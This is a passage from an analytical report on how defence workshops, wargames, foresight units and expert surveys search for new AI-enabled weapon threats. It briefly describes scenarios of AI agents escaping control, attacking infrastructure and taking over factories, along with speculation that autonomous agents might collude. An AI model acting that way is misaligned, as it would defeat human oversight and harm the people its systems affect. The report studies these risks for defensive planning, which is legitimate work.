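- AI is very capable and mostly controllable, but falls short of human ability in some important respects.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence that people have built.

The organisers preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They left out futures in which people broadly fail to control AI short of superintelligence, partly because they thought weaker systems would be easier to control. This was a reasonable way to fit the work into a day, but it meant about 30 well-informed people did not examine those futures.

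Participants received a background paper before the workshop. The scenario descriptions that Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted from it already contain many threats, including novel cyber and biological weapons, autonomous weapons that attack one part of a mixed population, and a sudden ability to find and neutralise the mobile nuclear forces a country relies on for retaliation. So when participants talked about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, they were mostly confirming or elaborating on what the organisers had written.

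Participants who discussed a superintelligence under American control suggested that its owner might sign an agreement with an adversary, pretend to destroy the system and keep developing it in secret. They also argued that believing a rival was about to achieve superintelligence could lead to conflict, even if the belief was false. In the discussion of very capable AI that fell short of superintelligence, participants suggested that autonomous agents might collude, and that people might automate some work so completely that nobody remembered how to do it by hand.

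These are strategies, motives and vulnerabilities, which lists of dangerous capabilities tend to leave out, but none is a new weapon. The scenario about uncontrollable superintelligence comes closest to an unlisted weapon. It includes biological weapons, swarms of drones and the possibility of a method as far beyond human imagination as a bulldozer is beyond an ant's. That method could be a new weapon, but the scenario doesn't suggest what it might be.

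Participants also viewed superintelligence differently depending on which country controlled it. They debated both its possible benefits and its dangers when the United States had the only one, but they identified no benefits when China did, and some called that "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Canadians may have good reasons to see the two cases differently, but people looking for threats in such a workshop are likely to list more for a rival than for an ally with the same technology.

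Participants in the Ottawa workshop thus searched mainly for the consequences of futures that the organisers had chosen. The workshop was meant to help governments design policy, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that they did not intend the report to be comprehensive.

### RAND's Day After AGI

RAND's exercises place participants in the middle of a crisis. RAND used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems, according to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AI series, participants play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president.

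*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group was all officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts.

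The exercise has two turns. In the first, the participants learn that a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have occurred around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the group and answers questions, and the group discusses courses of action that its imaginary staff has prepared. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

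Notetakers record what the participants want to know and what they wish the government already had. RAND's analysts then sort the notes into "key issues", "capabilities" and "playbooks" (plans that officials could prepare in advance). The most important issue in these runs was who had carried out the attack. The participants wanted to deter further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help at once if the attacker was an uncontrolled AI. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

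The finding is useful, and an exercise with no fixed threat might not have produced it. All four groups faced the same attack, so the analysts could see which problems kept coming up. But the participants only rehearsed responses to the attack and did not have to think of it or its cause. Smith and colleagues write that the research team chose the scenario because experts already discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control as major risks.

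The participants came close to searching for threats themselves when every group worried about what similar attacks might follow in the coming days. But they treated this as a gap in their information and asked for a better ability to analyse attacks and find vulnerabilities. The format did not require them to take the attacker's place and list possible next moves. They were more inventive about the response, suggesting ways to attack the AI agents that ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

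The designers of the biological exercise in the series likewise supplied the virus, but this exercise addressed novelty a little more directly. Shenk and colleagues report that participants' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, which is close to the difference between a better weapon and a new one.

It would be unfair to call this a failure, because the goal of the series is "not prediction but preparedness", according to Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the biological exercise. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of artificial general intelligence are so uncertain that American policy will probably develop through crises, and that plans made beforehand would help. Some of those plans would be useful against threats nobody has listed. For example, backup communications would help whether the attacker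 was a state, a terrorist group or an AI system.

With a small change, RAND could also use the exercise to search for unlisted threats. It could stop after the first turn and ask each group to write its own second turn. After several runs, analysts could compare the groups' possible causes and escalations with the designers' version. RAND already asks some groups to look back at how the government might have prevented the crisis, so participants could probably manage this, though it would take longer than two hours.

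### Do people have more ideas together or alone?

In most of these exercises, people talk in groups. The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised group "brainstorming" in the 1950s. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible and to postpone criticism. He claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

In *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?* (1958), Taylor, Berry and Block tested whether Yale students produced more ideas in groups or alone. Forty-eight students worked in twelve groups of four, and another 48 worked alone. All followed the brainstorming rules and had twelve minutes for each of three problems, one of which asked what would happen if everyone born in future had an extra thumb on each hand. The researchers then randomly pooled the lists from students who had worked alone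 into sets of four and removed the duplicates. The pooled lists contained an average of about 68 different ideas per problem, compared with about 37 from the real groups.

Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 experiments that made this comparison. In 18, people working alone produced more ideas in total than the same number of people talking together. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

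Diehl and Stroebe traced much of the loss to taking turns. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another group member was speaking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced roughly half as many ideas as those who did not. While people wait, they may forget an idea, decide it isn't worth mentioning or stop thinking of new ones. Fear of criticism and the temptation to leave the work to others seemed to matter less.

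Other people's ideas can still be useful. Valacich, Dennis and Connolly (1994), in *Idea Generation in Computer-Based Groups*, had people type their ideas at the same time and read one another's on a screen, so nobody had to wait. Large groups working this way produced more ideas than the same number of people working separately.

Organisers can apply these results with little effort by having participants write down their ideas before discussing them. The bioengineering panel did this when it collected suggestions from each member in advance, as did OpenAI when it asked the public for ideas about misuse in 2023. Team discussion at the Canadian game also seems to have left some ideas unused, since individuals wrote 16 cards themselves, though they may have got some of those ideas from listening to their teams.

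### Imagined failure and real disagreement

In threatcasting, people treat a future harm as a fact. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a similar exercise for plans, called a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down the reasons. In a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

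The experiments that Klein relied on support a narrower claim. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, had people explain past and future events, some certain and some only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they were correct.

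Veinott, Klein and Wiggins later tested the premortem itself in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university and compared the premortem with other ways of criticising it, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. This could help an overconfident defence ministry, but a loss of confidence does not mean that people have thought of new things that could go wrong.

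It also matters whether a red team's critics believe what they say. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups came up with more and better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter than when someone openly played the role. The devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for their existing view.

In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, while in others they disagreed, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported what they already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

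Organisers can find out what people think before inviting them, since they can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. A red team for AI weapons could include specialists who expect AI to transform warfare and others who think this unlikely. Each side would have a real reason to look for weaknesses in the other's account.

### From extra thumbs to weapons

Experts can have the same problems as the Yale students. *The Effect of Group Participation on Brainstorming Effectiveness for Two Industrial Samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) studied 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and on others in a group of four. In 23 of the 24 groups, the members produced more ideas when they worked alone, and the ideas were no worse.

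Taking turns would therefore probably slow down a group of weapons specialists too. The effect could be stronger in a military workshop, since junior officers may wait longer before they speak and may be less willing to say something odd in front of a general. These are good reasons to begin by having participants write down their ideas privately.

The problems at 3M were everyday ones, however, and the experiments favour ideas that one person can have in a few minutes. An idea about a new weapon may need someone who knows what an AI model can do, someone who knows how a defence system fails and someone who understands what a particular government wants. If each of them writes alone, their pooled list may contain all three facts but not the connection between them. Discussion is therefore more valuable here than in those experiments, especially if it comes after the private writing and the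 groups combine different specialities.

The number of ideas is also a poor measure of success in this field, because one threat that is new and real is worth more than ninety familiar ones. Experimenters could at least check whether an idea was missing from existing threat lists and whether independent specialists thought it feasible, without waiting decades to learn which warnings were right.

RAND is in a good position to run such an experiment. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its centre has already run hundreds of simulations. In a few dozen more, RAND could have members of randomly chosen groups write down possible attacks privately before talking. This could show whether writing privately first helps people who work on national security identify more unlisted threats.

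## What do foresight units in defence agencies do?

Governments and alliances use foresight units to keep watching the technologies discussed in workshops and games, which may take twenty years to mature. The workshops and games themselves end after a few hours or days, and their participants go back to their usual jobs. Foresight staff gather early signs of new technologies, judge how mature each one is, estimate what it could do in war, choose which ones to study further and report to the people who set budgets.

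Foresight units have to start early because armed forces buy slowly. *Emerging Technologies' Breadcrumbs* (Auger, Marcovitch and Cisneros Rosado, 2023) says that acquiring a new military capability takes from a few years to several decades. A warning about a weapon that is five years away comes too late if the defence against it takes ten years to buy.

How far ahead a unit looks depends mainly on whose decisions it supports. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) draws on interviews with staff at eleven US agencies and offices, six of them in defence or intelligence. Staff who looked no more than five years ahead wanted to respond quickly to technologies that were nearly ready. Those who looked five to twenty years ahead were mostly deciding what research to fund, and the few who looked further advised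 others on infrastructure and long-term strategy.

### Glowing moss in the Canadian framework

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the defence department's science agency, uses the Foresight to Action Framework, a procedure with five stages: detect, collate, assess, act and learn. A hypothetical garden moss, engineered to glow at night, can show how the stages work.

At the detection stage, analysts look for research topics that are still small but growing fast. DRDC's main tool for this, R&D Momentum, uses the number of scientific papers on each topic and how fast that number grew over a period. Analysts convert both figures into z-scores, as the organisers of the bioengineering scan did with their participants' scores. A topic with few papers and fast growth is "emerging", one with many papers and fast growth is "hot", and one with many papers and slow growth is "established".

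Suppose the average topic in a collection of plant research has 200 papers, with a standard deviation of 100, and grows by 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The topic of glowing moss has 40 papers and grows by 50% a year. Its z-scores are (40 − 200) / 100 = −1.6 for volume and (50 − 10) / 20 = +2 for growth, so it counts as emerging.

A few years earlier, the moss might have had ten papers and grown by 5% a year. Its scores would then have been −1.9 and −0.25, which fall in the part of the chart where both brand-new and disappearing topics appear. Auger and colleagues say that brand-new topics typically have the larger negative values, and DRDC repeats the calculation at intervals to see which way a topic is moving. But the tool is least informative when a topic is brand new, which is when it could give the earliest warning.

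At the collation stage, analysts find out what the technology is, how mature it is, who leads the research and what people already use it for. They bring in scientists, military personnel of various ranks, and policy and legal specialists, often in workshops built around future scenarios. In the invented case, a botanist explains that the moss grows slowly and needs damp ground. An engineer suggests using it to mark paths without electricity. A sergeant points out that an enemy could spread it around a camouflaged camp to make the camp visible at night, and a lawyer brings up the rules on releasing engineered organisms.

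The analysts then assess what this means for Canadian forces. They might decide that the moss is a minor risk and a modest opportunity. In response, the department could pay for a small trial of path markings and ask its analysts to watch for a faster-growing strain. At the learning stage, they would check after a year or two whether the trial was worthwhile and whether their judgement of the risk still held.

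A count of papers had drawn attention to the moss, but the sergeant thought of how it could be used against the camp. The framework therefore depends on the same kind of group discussion as a scenario workshop, because people still have to imagine the hostile uses.

The count is also slow, and it misses some developments. Auger and colleagues acknowledge that a signal in the scientific literature is already 12 to 18 months old when analysts detect it, which is a long time in AI research. Work that a company or an army keeps secret may never appear in the literature. The count also wouldn't pick out a new use for an established technology, although Auger and colleagues include new uses in their definition of radical novelty. DRDC supplements the count with Delphi surveys, workshops and contacts in other departments and countries. Auger and colleagues call R&D Momentum very reliable over ten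 years of use, but they give no figures for how many important technologies it identified or missed.

### NATO's trends report

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* describes six broad trends: changing areas of competition, a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology, a revolution in biotechnology, unequal access to resources, declining public trust, and growing dependence on technology. The report is advice for senior leaders and does not represent NATO's official position.

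NATO's experts estimated when each trend would reach full maturity and rated its likely impact on the alliance from 0 to 10, and the report gives the averages. Maturity is hard to judge partly because new technologies tend to attract inflated expectations and then disappointment before they become productive, as Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, notes in its account of a NATO futures workshop. According to the same account, NATO has removed "data" from its list of emerging and disruptive technologies because it regards the technology as mature, and has added new materials, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications.

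The trends report is of little use for finding weapons that aren't already on a list. Its chapter on competition covers anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons, cyberattacks and the combination of AI with robots, all of which planners already know about. It does describe one less familiar danger. The spread of AI may make the usual channels for calming a crisis inadequate, which could allow a small incident to become a war even without a new weapon.

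*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, argues that NATO's report relies on extending existing trends and neglects sharp breaks, such as the arrival of superintelligence. It also criticises NATO for not disclosing how many experts it surveyed, how it chose them or what part AI played in sorting the material. The second criticism matters more here, because NATO's averages, like a panel's, can hide a worried minority. Some of the article's other criticisms, such as the lack of indigenous perspectives, have little to do with weapons. The author used GPT-4o to help structure and polish the text.

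NATO has also started a horizon-scanning initiative on AI. *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* (Guarguaglini) describes its opening workshop in The Hague, where the Science and Technology Organization and NATO's communications agency brought together more than 80 AI experts from defence research, industry and universities. Human experts were to do the scanning, with AI as the subject. Participants also watched demonstrations of AI trained on NATO data, but these were separate from the scanning.

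Elsewhere, DRDC's Auger has worked on using machine learning to detect emerging technologies in scientific papers. But the staff Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed, both inside and outside the defence and intelligence agencies, distrusted automated forecasts. They wanted tools that would summarise what was already happening, with an analyst interpreting the results before they reached a decision-maker. Language models have improved greatly since 2016, so such tools are now much easier to build.

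### How the units differ

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) works to counter weapons of mass destruction, a narrower job than that of NATO's scientists. Its Strategic Trends Research Initiative pays universities and think tanks to study how the threat from these weapons may change. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), publishes *Global Strategic Trends*, and the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, follows particular technologies. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compares American military strength with that of other countries.

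| Unit | Mandate | Main methods | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Science and Technology Organization | Advise NATO and its members on science and technology | Expert surveys, open sources, workshops | Trends report, currently to 2045 |
| DRDC | Inform Canadian defence plans and investment | Counts of papers, Delphi surveys, workshops | Assessments of technologies, roadmaps |
| DTRA's trends research | Anticipate changes in weapons of mass destruction | Commissioned studies and dialogues | Reports on particular problems |
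| DCDC | Inform British defence strategy | Research and consultation on global trends | *Global Strategic Trends*, currently to 2055 |
| Office of Net Assessment | Compare US military prospects with those of rivals | Long studies, often by contractors | Reports for senior Pentagon leaders |

A unit's mandate affects which threats it is likely to recognise. DTRA's researchers know a great deal about how states and terrorists acquire weapons, but they may be slow to notice a threat that is not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. NATO's and DCDC's analysts can consider almost any subject, but their reports cover so many that few get detailed treatment. A new weapon that combined, say, cyber and biological techniques might therefore fall partly within several units' mandates without any unit being responsible for all of it.

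### Choosing among too many threats

Analysts can think of far more threats than they can study. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found that the volume of information overwhelmed many of them, and that some technologies developed too quickly for them to follow. As a result, many agencies responsible for emerging technologies were concentrating on technologies that were already available.

One remedy is to assess every threat briefly and examine only the worst in detail. *Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box* (Fox, 2018), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes such a procedure for homeland security. A team thinks up brief scenarios in which someone misuses a technology likely to reach the market within five to ten years. A red team challenges the scenarios, and the group ranks them. The team then develops only the top twelve in full and ranks those again. An agency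 can use the final list, ordered by destructiveness, to decide what to research first. Fox rightly warns against using it to set budgets, since the first threat might be a hundred times worse than the second or barely worse.

An early ranking carries the same risk for unfamiliar threats as a panel's vote. Analysts can reduce this risk by judging each threat on several separate factors and recording which one made it seem unimportant. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, provided a four-factor framework of this kind in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). The table applies it to the invented moss.

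| Factor | What the experts consider | Glowing moss used to expose a camp |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How easy it is to use, how fast it is developing, what stands in the way | Easy to use once garden shops sell it |
| Usability as a weapon | Whether someone could produce and deliver it, how much harm it would do, how predictable it is | Very poor: it grows slowly, depends on the weather and injures nobody |
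| Requirements of actors | The expertise, money and organisation an attacker needs | Very low: one person could do it |
| Potential for mitigation | Whether defenders could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and deal with the effects | High: soldiers would see the glow and could remove or cover the moss |

The moss hardly matters when judged on all four factors, although it would look alarming on the first and third alone because it is cheap and anyone could use it. A strain that spread overnight in dry weather would change the assessment, because the other two factors would then make it much more useful to an enemy. Analysts should watch for such a strain and needn't read every new paper about moss.

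The framework doesn't assign weights to its factors, and experts may disagree about the weights as well as the facts. AI makes the third factor harder to judge. If an AI model can supply expertise that attackers used to need, the requirements may fall for many technologies at once, and analysts would have to review old assessments as well as new threats. The 2018 committee was more concerned about people re-creating known viruses than designing entirely new pathogens, which it considered much harder. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but it depended on how difficult it was to design new pathogens, which AI could change.

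### The Office of Net Assessment

Two of the best-known American foresight offices lost their staff in 2025. One was the Office of Net Assessment, which looked 20 to 30 years into the military future. President Nixon created it in 1973, and its first director, Andrew Marshall, ran it until January 2015. According to a *New York Times* report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), it had about a dozen staff and cost about $10 million to $20 million a year. The Pentagon's total budget was about $850 billion.

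On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo closing the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He ordered officials to reassign its staff and cancel its contracts, but gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office to suit the new leadership's priorities (Breaking Defense, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley had complained for years that the office wasted money on outside contracts (The Independent, 2025).

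The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* says that Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget, citing a *Washington Post* report of 24 October 2025 that also described it as downgraded. However, the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), which is current to August 2026, lists net assessment among "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both could be true, because the Pentagon may have kept a small office while abolishing the senior post of director, who used to advise the defence secretary directly. If so, the analysts can still write assessments but can no longer take them directly to the secretary.

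Supporters of the office expected the closure to do serious damage. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) less than three weeks after the memo. The paper argued that the closure could strengthen China's position and increase the risk of miscalculation. Nobody has yet traced a particular military decision to the closure, but the office looked 20 years ahead, so the effects of losing it would take a long time to appear.

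### The intelligence community's futures staff

The other office was the Strategic Futures Group, part of the National Intelligence Council in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Every four years, the group published a *Global Trends* report on the following decades. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard eliminated the group as part of wider cuts. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and would have about 1,300 after the reorganisation.

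The ODNI fact sheet on the cuts describes the group's main role as producing the Global Trends report every four years. Gabbard's office explained the decision by saying that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda. Former officials instead blamed the report's treatment of climate change, which they said had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Either way, a foresight unit that publishes conclusions its leaders dislike is easy to close, because few people outside it depend on its work daily.

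Gabbard's plan also moved the core functions of the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other parts of ODNI (Defense One, 2025). This may have mattered more for weapons, because the centre's staff dealt with weapons of mass destruction, whereas *Global Trends* gave readers a general picture of the future. The staff's work may continue, but under managers who also oversee many other subjects. ODNI has kept shrinking. In June 2026, its acting director removed roughly 50 more people in less than a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

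### Outside reviews

Concern that the Pentagon was missing new threats is much older than these closures. After opponents surprised American forces with technologies not usually thought of as weapons, the Pentagon's research directorate and the Defense Intelligence Agency commissioned two reports from the National Academies, published in 2009 and 2010. The first, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, recommended a permanent system that would combine information from many sources to identify potentially "game-changing" technologies. Analysts could add new signals to the system and correct old judgements, whereas a one-off study would go out of date.

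The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) reports that the US Army does plenty of foresight work but finds "no substantive evidence of integration" between that work and the army's laboratories. Almost none of the army's many methods for studying the future produced results precise enough for its scientists to use.

The committee compared three programmes, including Focused Excursions and the Futures Studies Program. Focused Excursions are quarterly events in which scientists and soldiers explore what might be possible in 2040 and later. The Futures Studies Program develops the army's ideas about how it will fight in that period. Its meetings are usually classified "secret", which limits who can attend and read the results. Both programmes admit only army personnel, and the scenarios mostly come from senior commanders and the army's concepts centre, so scientists have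 little chance to suggest threats the commanders haven't considered.

The third programme, the Mad Scientist Initiative, began in response to the 9/11 Commission's criticism that the government had lacked imagination. It works in public, through channels such as a blog and podcast, and involves universities, companies and national laboratories. The committee praised its ideas and its range of participants. But it has very few staff and no established way to turn its ideas into research projects, and its organisers have struggled to get their scenarios into army wargames.

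The programme most open to unfamiliar ideas therefore had the weakest connection to decisions. The committee saw an opportunity to correct this because the army was merging the command that ran Mad Scientist with the one responsible for the other two programmes. It recommended giving the army's senior scientists a larger role and setting up a shared army system for recording ideas and tracking what happens to them. This proposal resembles the 2010 one, which was for the whole defence and intelligence community, and the similarity suggests that the problem has lasted at least sixteen years.

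Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told the committee that surprise usually comes from when and how someone uses a technology, and seldom from the technology itself. If he is right, a unit that only tracks inventions will miss most surprises. It also needs people who think about opponents, as the sergeant did in the moss example.

### Did warnings change decisions?

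There are few documented cases of foresight reports influencing defence strategy. The clearest recent one is the science and technology strategy that NATO (2025) adopted in June 2025 to replace one from 2018. NATO says the strategy takes account of the macro trends report, and it includes commitments to better foresight and more investment in areas such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. But many governments were already increasing their spending on these technologies, so NATO might have made the same commitments without the report.

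Part of the difficulty is proving influence, because much of the advice is secret and large military decisions have many causes. A unit could make its influence easier to judge by recording what planners intended before a warning and comparing it with what they did afterwards, much as the Canadian technology game compares plans made with and without an invented system. Analysts could do this at the learning stage of the Canadian framework.

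The strongest claim of influence concerns the Office of Net Assessment. In a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), Andrew Krepinevich argues that the office's analysts anticipated the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge several decades ahead, and that their work repeatedly changed American strategic thinking. Krepinevich is not neutral, because he used to work at the office and was defending it when it was about to close. Even if he is right, the office's main warning was about a rival country's growing power, not a new kind of weapon.

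## What have exercises on AI and weapons found?

Since 2017, several research groups have used workshops, Delphi surveys and the IDEA protocol to ask experts how AI might change weapons. Most of the threats in their published results are existing weapons that AI could make easier to obtain or more effective.

### Two early workshops

In February 2017, researchers from universities, companies and civil-society groups met in Oxford for two days to discuss how people might misuse AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote up the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They considered only technology that had at least been demonstrated or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more effective and to introduce new ones. Their examples included automated hacking, fake speech and video, phishing messages tailored to individual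 victims, and swarms of drones.

University College London held a similar workshop in 2019 with 31 people from universities, government and business (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, *AI-enabled future crime*, 2020). The participants ranked 20 crimes by the harm they would do, the profit they would bring, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to stop. The six crimes in the top group were impersonation with fake audio or video, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. Military robots and autonomous attack drones were in the middle group.

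Much of this has happened. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues, and voters in New Hampshire received phone calls imitating President Biden's voice. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can steer themselves to a target after an operator picks it. But as far as is publicly known, terrorists who ram crowds with vehicles still drive the vehicles themselves.

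Most of the items that came true were techniques that researchers had already demonstrated or that criminals already used in simpler forms. The two groups that listed these items deserve credit for taking them seriously early, but they did not have to think of an unknown weapon.

### A 21% chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The study covered 24 categories of risk, from discrimination to weapons, and each expert rated only the categories they knew about. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

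The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds, the experts saw the panel's ratings and one another's comments.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the four categories with the highest figures among the five that the experts judged most severe:

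| Category | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The first two categories overlap, so their figures can't be added together. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or an AI system pursuing its own goals. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

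In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 categories as their greatest concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Each category would have received 12.5% if everyone had picked three at random, so this is still a real preference.

### The threshold for "catastrophic"

The 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons includes outcomes other than mass death. Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas. For physical harm, the top level was more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. For financial loss, it was at least $100 billion. Other areas had thresholds described in words, such as infrastructure collapse across a continent or a global collapse of democracy.

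The financial threshold matters most for this category, because cybercrime is already very expensive. The researchers set the threshold at $10 billion in pilot tests, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Even so, one expert said that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the catastrophic level, which the expert took to be $20 billion a year (presumably $100 billion spread over five years). Someone who reasons this way could put nearly all their points on "catastrophic" without expecting any deaths.

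The study therefore gives no probability that a weapon made with AI will kill a million people, which would have required a separate question. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which estimates for catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so their figures are not comparable with the study's either.

The rating scale may also have raised the lower figures. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave all 24 categories at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among several options tend to make the shares too equal. The scale had five levels of harm, so an equal share is 20%. This tendency could turn a belief of 1% into an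 answer of 5%, but it can't explain an average of 21%, which is slightly above an equal share.

### What the interval covers

The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many random samples from the experts' answers, allowing repeats, and averages each one. The interval contains the middle 95% of these averages. It shows roughly how much the result might have changed with a different set of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

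The interval also gives a clue to how much the experts disagreed. Half its width is 6.2 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 3.2. At most 84 people rated this category, and the standard deviation of individual answers is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of people:

3.2 × √84 ≈ 29 percentage points

If fewer than 84 people answered, the figure would be somewhat smaller. Since nobody could answer below zero, a spread this large around an average of 21% suggests that many experts gave low estimates and a minority gave very high ones, so 21% is probably not the typical expert's opinion. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

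The reduction to 12% with mitigations is even harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined strict controls on AI developers and another a few voluntary guidelines. High figures also have more room to fall than low ones. The result shows that the experts thought action would help, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of any particular policy.

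### Who answered

The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. People who are worried about AI may be more willing to spend hours on a survey about its risks, and may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government. The small number of government staff matters for weapons, because officials with access to secret intelligence may know of programmes that academics don't.

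None of the experts had to show a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because general forecasters would lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical categories. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Hardly any of the events in question have had time to happen, so this difference doesn't prove the specialists wrong.

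### Ranking without discovery

The researchers took their 24 categories from the AI Risk Repository, in which Slattery and colleagues had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The panel could therefore rank known categories of threat, but the researchers did not ask it to find new ones.

An expert who had thought of an unlisted weapon would have had to score it under "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers using AI to "develop new or enhance existing weapons", along with writing cheaper malware and using weapons to cause mass harm. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether an expert feared an unknown weapon or only malware.

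The experts could describe new threats in written comments, but the researchers chose which comments to reprint partly by whether they reflected a pattern among several experts. An idea that only one expert had would not meet that criterion, and it also tends to disappear in a panel's average. In one reprinted comment, an expert expects AI agents to find routes for cyberattack that security professionals don't know exist, but doesn't describe any. The researchers have made their data public, so somebody could search the remaining comments for ideas that appear only once.

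### Evolution or revolution?

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's trends programme paid for a more detailed study, *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which covered only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Bajema and Zarka began with a literature review and interviews, then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop on what might happen over the next five to ten years. Most core questions received 17 to 53 responses, with the fewest for chemical weapons and the most for biological ones.

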